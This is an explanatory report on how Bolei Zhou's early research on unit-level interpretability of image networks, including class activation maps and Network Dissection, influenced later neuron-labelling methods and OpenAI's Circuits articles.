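# Bolei Zhou's influence on later mechanistic interpretability research

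## Object detectors and class activation maps

Bolei Zhou is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), known for early research on what the individual parts of an image-recognising neural network respond to. According to his online CV, he did his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2013 to 2018 under Antonio Torralba, with a thesis called *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence*. He taught in Hong Kong before joining UCLA in 2022, and much of his later work concerns image generation and self-driving vehicles. *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (Zhou, 2025) also lists him as chief AI scientist of Coco Robotics, which runs delivery robots.

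Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the parts and computations inside it. Several later projects in the field look like continuations of the work Zhou and his co-authors did at MIT between 2014 and 2017, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence. A later researcher could have picked up the habit of studying single units from Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, whom Zhou's own papers credit with an earlier procedure for visualising what activates each unit. This report therefore counts influence only where a later author cites Zhou's work for a particular claim, reuses its method, data or trained model, or worked on both projects.

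Zhou wrote this section's two main papers with Aditya Khosla, Agata Lapedriza, Aude Oliva and Torralba. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling of units, and David Bau and Zhou share equal credit for it.

### Units and activation maps

An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. It repeats this across the image to produce a new grid, called an activation map, with high numbers where the image matched the filter. Each channel of the layer is a unit, or neuron, and produces one activation map, with one number for each position in the image.

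In AlexNet, the 2012 network that prompted much of this research, the first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Filters in the next layer take the first layer's maps as input, so they can respond to combinations of simple patterns, and later convolutional layers build on earlier ones in the same way. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, usually by keeping only the highest value in each neighbourhood. Fully connected layers follow the last convolutional stage. Each of their units takes every number from the stage below as input, and their outputs are no longer arranged in a grid. The final layer gives one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

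Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on a large collection of images. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so no document records what a given unit is for, and researchers have to find out by experiment.

### The 2014 experiment

Most people who looked inside image-classification networks had used ones trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object in them. Those results are hard to judge because it is unclear which parts of a dog, for example, a network should pick out. Networks trained on scenes are easier to judge because scenes contain things with names, such as the bed, lamp and walls in a bedroom.

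*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015; first posted in December 2014) compared two networks with the same architecture. One had learned 1,000 object categories from 1.3 million ImageNet images. The other had learned 205 scene categories from 2.4 million images in Places, a database that Zhou, Lapedriza, Jianxiong Xiao, Torralba and Oliva had published earlier in 2014. The labels in Places name the scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", but not the objects in it, so any units that detected beds or paintings must have developed as the network learned to recognise scenes.

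The team began by simplifying images. They split a correctly classified photograph into segments, removed the segment whose loss least lowered the score for the correct category, and repeated this until the network got the answer wrong. The last version it classified correctly contained roughly the least the network needed. When they ran the procedure on photographs in which people had outlined every object, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, walls in 28% and windows in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries.

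Next they asked which part of an image drives a given unit. They took the images that activated the unit most and covered a small spot in each with a random patch 11 pixels square, moving the patch three pixels at a time to make about 5,000 altered copies per image. A large change in activation meant that the covered spot mattered. They averaged these measurements over the top images to find the region the unit uses, which was much smaller than the architecture allows. A unit in the last convolutional stage could draw on a square 195 pixels wide, but in the scene network the measured width averaged 72 pixels.

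Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each unit by looking at the relevant regions of the 60 images that activated it most. They typed a name for the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and put the theme into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To screen out careless answers, workers had to reject three planted images before submitting. A unit's precision is the share of images that fit its label, which was 84% for a unit labelled "lamps" and 54% for one labelled "shrubs".

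Around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple shapes, while those in later layers responded more often to objects and scenes. The scene network had more object detectors (units that respond mainly where a particular recognisable thing appears) than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network was trained with object labels. Fifteen of the scene network's units detected buildings, and six detected lamps, each a different type.

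Frequency partly explains which objects the network learned to detect. Across object classes, the number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurs in annotated scene photographs. The correlation rose to 0.84 when the team instead counted the scene categories for which each object was the most informative clue. Training a network to tell scenes apart seems to produce detectors for whatever distinguishes them. This evidence is correlational, and the team did not switch off units in this experiment to test whether recognition suffered.

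Zhou and colleagues also report that 115 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage of the scene network did not detect objects. They suggest this could be due to incomplete learning or to a second code made of textures and parts, and they do not rule out that the network uses other representations alongside objects.

A harsher objection is that a unit's 60 strongest responses don't show whether it detects an object. A unit whose 60 strongest responses are all to lamps may still miss most lamps and respond fairly strongly to thousands of other things. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured the hit rates and false alarms of AlexNet units on more than 700,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. Even the most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. The same was true of units that Zhou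 and his co-authors had described as object detectors in two newer networks. Gale, Martin and colleagues argue that precision overstates selectivity and that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

The disagreement is partly about what "detector" means. Gale and colleagues require a detector to sort whole images by class, which is stricter than requiring it to respond most strongly to one kind of thing. The 2014 work did measure average precision, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and misses, but the results were very uneven. The bed unit reached 81.1% and the wardrobe unit 12.7%, so "detector" is a fair name for some of these units but overstates what others do. Even the bed unit's highlighted area matched real beds only loosely, with an intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together) of 24.6%.

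### Class activation maps

Knowing that a unit detects lamps does not explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a bedroom. Fully connected layers separate the unit from the classification and scramble the positional information. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) replaced those layers with global average pooling, which reduces each activation map to its average, followed by a single layer of weights from those averages to the classes. Min Lin and colleagues had already introduced this kind of pooling to guard against overfitting. The MIT group claimed as new the observation that it lets a network locate objects.

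Write f_k(x, y) for the activation of unit k at one position, F_k for its average over all positions, and w_k for the weight that connects the unit to some class. The class score is a weighted sum of the averages:

score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

Weighting and averaging can trade places without changing the result. So one can weight the maps and add them up first, and take the average last. The sum before averaging is the class activation map, or CAM:

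M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Take two units on a 2 by 2 grid, with weights of 2 and −1.

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| CAM: 2 × unit 1 − 1 × unit 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 1 |

From the averages, the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The average of the CAM is also 1, as it must be. The map also shows that the upper left corner raised the class score and the lower right corner lowered it. (The original paper sums over positions without dividing by their number, which would make the score 4 and leave the map unchanged.) This step is exact. The last step, overlaying the map on the photograph, is less precise because the map has to be stretched and each of its cells depends on a wide patch of pixels.

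To test the maps, the team drew a box around the largest connected area above 20% of a map's maximum and compared it with boxes drawn by people. An answer counted as right if any of five guesses had the correct class and a good enough box. Their best network, a modified GoogLeNet trained without boxes, had an error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test set, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet trained with boxes. Zhou and colleagues put this comparison in their abstract, but it makes the method look slightly better than it is, because GoogLeNet is the stronger network. GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%. The 37.1% also depended on a hand-tuned rule for choosing boxes, without which the error was 42.9%. The new ending usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

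A short section near the end of the paper may matter more to later interpretability research than the localisation score. Each unit has one weight per class, so the team could rank the units by their weight for a class and then use the 2014 methods to see what the top units detected. For "Lakeland terrier" they detected dog faces and body fur, and for "living room" they detected sofas, tables and fireplaces. The weights therefore connect what the units represent to what the network outputs. The ranking covers only the last layer, and it ignores how strongly a unit fires, so a highly ranked unit may be inactive on a particular image and add nothing to that image's score.

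### Grad-CAM and the randomisation tests

CAM works only on networks that end in average pooling and one layer of weights, so anyone with a different network had to rebuild and retrain it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed that restriction by getting the weights from gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation map shows, for each position, how much the score would change if the activation there rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these numbers over the map to get the unit's weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. In the 2 by 2 case, the gradients are 2/4 and −1/4, and the weighted sum is the CAM divided by four, with 2 in the upper left corner and −1 in the lower right.

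Grad-CAM clearly shows CAM's influence by the test set out above. Selvaraju and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the CAM paper, call their method "a generalization of CAM". Its use spread to image captioning and question answering, and other researchers applied it to medical imaging.

People tend to trust a heat map that highlights the dog in an image, even though a plain edge detector, which uses no information about the network, highlights the dog too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a heat map depends on what the network learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and checks whether the map changes. The second compares the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of one trained on the correct labels. If the maps hardly differ in these tests, they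 cannot be explaining what the network learned.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant from the same paper that multiplies the map by the output of another method, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the team randomised. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear on a measure of structural similarity between images, where its maps from the ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the failing methods. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found that Grad-CAM's maps degraded strongly under randomisation, as they should, while those of the other methods in the comparison did not.

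The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM can pass it and still point to the wrong place, because it averages gradients across positions. Suppose a unit has a 2×2 activation map with a 4 in both the upper left and lower right corners, and the network gives those positions weights of 3 and −1. The true contributions are 12 and −4. Grad-CAM averages the four weights (3, 0, 0 and −1) to 0.5 and marks both corners with a 2, so the region that lowered the score looks as important as the one that raised it.

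Their remedy multiplies each activation by its own gradient before summing. They also proved that all three methods give the same explanation when applied to the last convolutional layer of a CAM-type network. The original map was therefore exact, and extending the method to other networks made it inexact.

### From units to directions

Even an exact heat map shows only where the evidence lies, not what it is. Zhou, Yiyou Sun, Bau and Torralba tried to show both in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018), to which the first three contributed equally.

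Their starting point is that a class's weights, taken together, form a direction: a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. Concepts can have directions too. For each of 660 objects and object parts, the team trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from the layer's activations, and the classifier's weights, once standardised, gave the concept's direction. They then approximated the class direction as a sum of concept directions:

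w(class) = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r

Here each q is a concept direction, each s is a positive coefficient, and r is the residual that the chosen concepts leave unexplained. A greedy procedure repeatedly adds the concept that shrinks the residual most. Each term, including the residual, has its own heat map, and these maps sum to the CAM. For one photograph that a network classified as a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while 40.2% was unlabelled. The breakdown can expose odd reasoning, as when one network correctly recognised a crosswalk partly because of its "airplane" direction.

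Been Kim and colleagues also moved from units to directions, publishing concept activation vectors in the same year, and Zhou and colleagues cite this as concurrent work. The review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) finds that both groups derive concept vectors in the same way, but Kim's group applies them at any layer to measure a concept's importance, while the MIT group uses them to decompose the final weights. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) directly reuses the concept vectors that the MIT group released in one of its comparisons. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) also gives each named concept its own heat map, but it uses a different family of methods for comparison, and the similarity alone does not establish influence.

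Paid raters found the decomposition's explanations more reasonable on average than those of CAM, Grad-CAM or Network Dissection, but the randomisation tests are a reason not to rely on what looks reasonable to people. The residual is the better guide to how much the decomposition explains. It averaged 65.9% for scene classification with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, so most of what drove the network's answers lay outside all 660 concepts. The authors add that a larger dictionary might not close the gap, because a network may rely on visual features that correspond to no human concept.

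## Network Dissection and the automatic labelling of neurons

The 2014 labels came from paid workers who looked at each unit's top images. This was feasible for AlexNet, but later networks have thousands of units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer journal version of the Network Dissection paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues point out that human evaluation doesn't scale to a network like ResNet. Their method uses labels that people had already put on images instead of asking people to judge each unit.

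### How the method labels a unit

The labels come from Broden, an image set that Bau and colleagues built by merging five existing collections. They tested units against 1,197 Broden concepts, which range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

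The method runs the Broden images through a trained network and collects one unit's activation maps. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed across all positions and images. It then enlarges each map to the size of the annotated image by interpolation and marks the pixels above the threshold. For each concept, it computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked pixels and the labelled regions, summing the intersections and unions over all images before dividing. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

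Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 400 pixels overlap. Together the two regions cover 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11. An overlap of only 154 pixels would be enough to pass the 0.04 threshold, since the IoU would be 154/3,846. A "lamp detector" with that overlap would have 85% of its marked area on things other than lamps and would miss 95% of the lamp area.

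The strongest responses of a unit that scores just above 0.04 for lamps still fall on lamps about ten times as often as chance would predict, though this is much weaker than "detector" suggests. If the 1,000 pixels the unit marks are 0.5% of the total, the total is 200,000, and lamps cover 1.5% of it. A unit unrelated to lamps would then hit about 15 lamp pixels. The fixed 0.5% also limits the scores of large concepts. A concept that covers a tenth of all pixels can't score above 0.05, even if every pixel the unit marks falls on it. Bau and colleagues found that a different IoU threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the threshold is safer for comparing networks than for deciding whether a single unit is a detector.

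To check the labels, the team compared them with the phrases workers had written earlier for units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, new raters saw 15 images with the regions of strongest activation highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. They didn't know whether a person or the method had supplied the phrase. At the top convolutional layer, they judged 71% of the method's labels descriptive, against 91% of the human ones. At the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The journal version also breaks down the top-layer results by type of concept. The method did much worse than people on textures (39% against 96%) and slightly better on scenes (86% against 81%), though only 21 units detected scenes. All these figures exclude units that people couldn't name, including 62 of the 256 at the top layer.

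Bau and colleagues also state that the method can't identify what a unit responds to if Broden has no label for it, a limit that shaped most of the later work. Such a unit either scores too low to count or gets the label of something that happens to overlap.

### Logical combinations, free text and unmarked images

One response was to combine the existing labels. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Broden, the 0.5% threshold and IoU, but searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They say their approach shares its intuition with Network Dissection, and limiting formulas to one concept gives exactly the 2017 method. Their search starts with single concepts, then repeatedly adds one concept to each of the ten best formulas and keeps the ten best results.

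In a network trained on Places365, a later version of Zhou's scene data, Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. For the same unit, a ten-concept formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields reached 0.17. Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of that rise is automatic, because a longer formula is only chosen if it fits better. Reading the formulas was more informative. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seemed meaningless until they saw that the unit responded to vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label.

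Later papers have repaired parts of this procedure. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco object that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, and instead produce separate formulas for several activation ranges. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the problem that the search can miss the best formula. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses regions marked by a model instead of by people, so that users can choose their own concepts.

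MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) by Evan Hernandez, Sarah Schwettmann, Bau, Torralba and others, replaced the list of concepts with natural-language descriptions. The paper criticises earlier automatic methods, including Network Dissection, for needing a fixed set of labels and so missing unexpected behaviour. MILAN keeps the 2017 method of representing a unit by the images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. Three workers per unit wrote descriptions of these regions for about 20,000 units in seven networks, and the team trained a captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions.

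Captioning models tend towards vague phrases that fit almost anything. MILAN counters this by scoring a description d for a unit's image regions E as

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions that way, and the second raises the score of phrases that people rarely use. For example, if "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for this unit and 0.05 for units in general, and "dog ears" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.0005, then "animals" scores −1.7 and "dog ears" scores −1.0. The more specific phrase scores higher even though it is slightly less probable for this unit.

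On four networks held out of training, MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions, while Network Dissection's labels scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The measure compares wording, so it favours MILAN, which was trained to write like the annotators. MILAN also made errors, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for human descriptions to learn from by using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together. Oikarinen and Weng credit Network Dissection as the first work to inspect the function of each unit automatically, and they keep its goal of matching each unit's activity to a concept. For every image, CLIP-Dissect averages the unit's activation map to a single number, and CLIP separately scores how well each of 20,000 common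 English words fits the image. The unit's label is the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activity.

Units in a network's final layer allow a fair test of labelling methods, because each stands for a class whose name is known. On 267 scene classes with names in Broden, Network Dissection gave the exact name for 43.8%. CLIP-Dissect gave it for 58.1%, using the same images and concepts but without marked regions. CLIP-Dissect can label five layers of a 50-layer ResNet in four minutes. However, it averages each unit's activation map, which discards where in the image the unit responded.

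### Labelling with language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) extended automatic labelling to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller language model. GPT-4 first receives passages of text with a neuron's activation at each word or word fragment and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*, notes for a class in Bau's lab). GPT-4 then predicts the activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations. According to OpenAI's summary, the technique does poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

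Scoring a label by how well it predicts a unit's activity is close to what Network Dissection does with IoU. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) puts MILAN and the OpenAI work in one line of research, and Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, list both alongside Network Dissection. In their contributions statement, Bills and colleagues credit Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and William Saunders with the first version of the scoring. Cammarata had worked on OpenAI's Circuits articles, so Network Dissection may have had some indirect influence on the OpenAI work, but the evidence here, including the later groupings, shows only that the projects are similar.

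The case for influence is stronger with MAIA, an agent that labels units by experimenting on them. Torralba, a co-author of Network Dissection, co-wrote the MAIA paper, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), with Hernandez and Schwettmann, who had co-written MILAN. According to MIT CSAIL's project page for MAIA, labelling with learned models mostly produces a single untested hypothesis from a limited set of inputs. MAIA still starts from images that strongly activate the unit, as its predecessors did, but it can then generate new images or edit existing ones and measure the response. If the top images all show dogs with tennis balls, it can remove the ball and check whether the activation drops. It revises its hypothesis after each experiment.

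Other groups have built directly on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts its programming interface, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses it to label visual concepts in at most 25 rounds. LINE has a simpler loop, in which a small language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the unit's average response is the score that guides the next proposal. For one unit, the proposals moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated it more strongly. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that on average 25% of the concepts LINE found were missing from predefined vocabularies, so the limit Bau and colleagues stated in 2017 still matters for methods that use a fixed list.

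### How researchers judge the labels

In the 2017 human check, people judged whether a label fit the images that most activated a unit. The label "animal" would pass for a unit that responds only to dogs, because every dog is an animal. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object to such checks for much the same reason that Gale and colleagues objected to the 2014 labels: the top images don't show how the unit responds to all the others. The 2025 paper calls the measured quantity recall because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, whereas the 2014 paper treated the unit as the predictor and called the same quantity precision.

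The choice of measure can change whether a concept seems to explain a unit. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, simulate a rare concept in proportions equivalent to 10,000 images, where the concept appears in 10 and the unit is active on 500, including 9 of those 10. The unit's activity correctly indicates whether the concept is present on 95% of images, and the unit is active on 90% of the images that contain the concept. Yet only 1.8% of the images that activate the unit show the concept, and the IoU is also 1.8%. The same researchers had earlier proposed two tests to rule out unsuitable measures. One measure that passes is the correlation, over all images, between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept.

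Oikarinen and colleagues used it to study 100 units from each of two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Five methods each labelled every unit, giving 1,000 unit-label pairs. For each pair, two raters looked at 90 images and picked those that showed the concept. The team mostly chose images where the unit was active and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, detected the concept, then corrected the estimate for this selection. This sampling and a better way of combining unreliable ratings cut the cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

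An earlier automated version of the study, which used SigLIP instead of human raters, determined which methods entered the human study. The table gives the average correlations for some of these methods.

| Method | Automated, ResNet-50 | Automated, transformer | Human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | not included |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not included |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.160 |
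| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.195 |

Linear Explanations, a 2024 method by Oikarinen and Weng, did best in this comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is fitted to the whole range of activations. The method can describe a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it was limited to one concept per unit. MAIA did no better than simpler methods, and using it to label 100 ResNet-50 units cost about $65.

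This ranking should be treated with caution because members of the team had developed three of the five methods in the human study, including the top two. Broden also lacks many of the animal species that ImageNet units respond to, and the authors concede that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes. The low scores are probably more important than the ranking. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activity, although rating errors lower this figure somewhat.

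A label could also score highest by chance because of the particular images used. Yan and colleagues treat those images as a random sample and bound the error this can cause. With 1,000 candidate concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, their formula puts the chosen concept within about 0.05 of the best one on the list if the measure is simple agreement between unit and concept. For IoU, only images where the unit is active or the concept is present count. With 500 such images, the margin grows to about 0.21, which is larger than most of the IoU scores above. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors will be smaller. The bounds don't cover concepts that aren't on the list.

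To measure stability, Yan and colleagues redrew the image set at random 100 times and labelled the units again each time. Network Dissection's labels changed less than CLIP-Dissect's, which were more varied and included abstract words such as "fostering". The researchers suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses where in the image a unit responds, which CLIP-Dissect discards.

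When two things nearly always appear together, a unit that responds to one may be labelled as the other, and larger samples or better statistics don't help. If cats often sit in cartons, for example, a unit that responds to cartons may get the label "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) pairs each image that strongly activates a unit with a similar one that barely does, and subtracts what the two have in common before choosing a label. This method gave one unit the label "spider web" where others gave "spider" or "garden spider", and images of webs did activate the unit strongly. The subtraction can go too far, as when a unit for elephants got the label "elephant tree" because the comparison images showed other animals from the same habitat.

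On average, images generated from their labels activated the units 6% more strongly than images generated from CLIP-Dissect's, but Linear Explanations had the highest correlation with activity on real images. The gap between results on generated and real images is even wider for LINE. It scored 0.97 out of 1 for a ResNet-50 on *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that checks whether generated images of a label activate the unit more than control images do, but its correlation on real images was only 0.08. LINE picks its labels by the response to generated images, so the benchmark resembles LINE's own procedure. The 2026 CVPR tutorial *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models* describes the field as fragmented and lacking standardised evaluation.

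### Labelling neurons in monkeys

Bau and colleagues said in 2017 that their procedure resembled how neuroscientists study biological neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied automatic labelling to 438 biological neurons from the macaque visual area V1 and 205 from V4. They cite Network Dissection as an early systematic method that needed a predefined vocabulary, and say that their framework extends recent work on agents, including MAIA. Tamar Rott Shaham, MAIA's first author, is a co-author of the paper.

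For each neuron, the team trained a "digital twin", a network that predicts the neuron's response to an image, and used it to pick the 15 photographs out of 1.2 million that should excite the neuron most. A language model condensed descriptions of these photographs into a hypothesis, and an image generator made new pictures from the hypothesis. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best picture, after adjustments to position, size and rotation, produced a response above the 95th percentile of the neuron's responses to natural images. Random photographs with the same adjustments did so for 8.8%. These responses are the digital twins' predictions, and the team did not show the new pictures to the monkeys.

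## What OpenAI's Circuits articles took from this work

Automatic labelling gives a unit a name but doesn't explain how the network computes the unit's response. In March 2020 a team at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of nine short articles in the online journal Distill. Most of them concern InceptionV1, an image network with about 10,000 neurons. The team wanted to work out what each neuron detects and how the connections between neurons produce that response. InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the design that the MIT group had modified for class activation maps.

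### Citations, data and a lecture

The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), makes three claims. The first is that neural networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The article acknowledges that others had already suggested the first and third claims, but does not say this about the second.

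Olah and colleagues cite the 2014 detector paper and Network Dissection (numbers 17 and 18 of the article's 44 references) to support their remark that "there's even a small literature" on meaningful neurons, and again in a picture caption and a footnote on the same subject. Each time, they cite the two papers alongside other work, including research on word vectors and on a neuron that tracks the sentiment of product reviews. The reference list does not include the CAM paper or the paper that introduced the Places database. In the acknowledgements, Olah and colleagues write that all their work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Alex Mordvintsev, who had explored vision models earlier, but they do not mention Zhou, Bau or Torralba.

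The thread engages most closely with Network Dissection in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point to labels they think are wrong. They sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families by hand, and they note that their categories are in some ways similar to Network Dissection's. But in layer mixed3b, Network Dissection weakly matched many units to whole objects, which such an early layer is unlikely to detect, when the units seemed to detect curves, boundaries or eyes. Unit 372's best match was "cat", but the team thinks it detects whiskers pointing left. Such errors probably occur because Network Dissection uses a fixed list of labels, a limitation Bau and colleagues had acknowledged.

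Two later articles in the thread, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) and *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), don't cite any of Zhou's work. Outside the thread, much the same team studied the neurons of CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which cites both the 2014 paper and Network Dissection.

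The thread also relied on data from Zhou's group. To find out whether different networks learn the same features, the team looked at models trained on Places365 as well as ImageNet, and found a couple of the same low-level features in both. One is the high-low frequency detector, a neuron that responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as the edge between a sharp object and a blurred background. InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet, has fifteen of these in one layer, and Schubert and colleagues found candidates for three orientations in an AlexNet trained on Places. A feature that appears in networks trained on both scenes and objects is less likely to be a quirk of ImageNet. But the comparison covered few features, and Olah and colleagues call their evidence on this point anecdotal.

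Olah also spoke at Zhou's tutorial at CVPR 2020. In his talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he listed "Zhou et al 2014" among the evidence for neurons that track something meaningful. His slides also listed sceptical work, including an ablation study by Ari Morcos and colleagues and research by Robert Geirhos and colleagues on how heavily ImageNet networks rely on texture. The tutorial can't be where the programme came from, because it took place three months after *Zoom In* appeared, and Olah had started trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. The record supports only a narrower influence. The OpenAI team used Zhou's findings as evidence that meaningful neurons exist and used models trained on his data for comparison, but did not adopt his group's labelling method.

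### Testing what a neuron detects

Olah's slides show why the team wanted more than the images that most activate a neuron. One InceptionV1 neuron fires most strongly for photographs of dogs' heads. It might detect heads, only snouts, or a fur texture found only on heads, and its top images could look much the same in each case.

Feature visualisation helps to separate these possibilities. The procedure starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the picture is causal evidence, unlike a collection of photographs. For the dog neuron, the picture showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head. The 2014 experiment had also intervened on images, by covering small patches, but only on images that already activated the unit.

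The team most thoroughly tested ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Most researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain head detectors. The team chose curves as a modest step from edges towards the more disputed features.

Feature visualisation produced curves for these neurons even when the team added a term that rewarded variety. When the team rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. Simple drawings of curves excited the neurons more than photographs did, and some pushed activation 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

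The team also ran into the problem that Gale and colleagues raise about object detectors. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated a particular curve neuron. When the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained a suitable curve. But strong firing is so rare that most of the images he classed as curves seemed to fall in the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve, which would have shown how many curves the neuron missed.

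They instead weighted each activation level by its size, so that strong responses counted for more. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output. This is a sensible measure of what the neuron passes on to later layers, but it doesn't show what Gale and colleagues asked about, which is how many of all curves the neuron detects.

### Reading the weights between neurons

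The OpenAI team identified what neurons detect so that they could interpret the weights between them. A weight of 0.3, for example, is easy to interpret only once one knows that it connects a wheel detector to a car detector. Olah compares the task to reading a computer program without being told what the variables stand for. The reader has to work that out before the instructions make sense.

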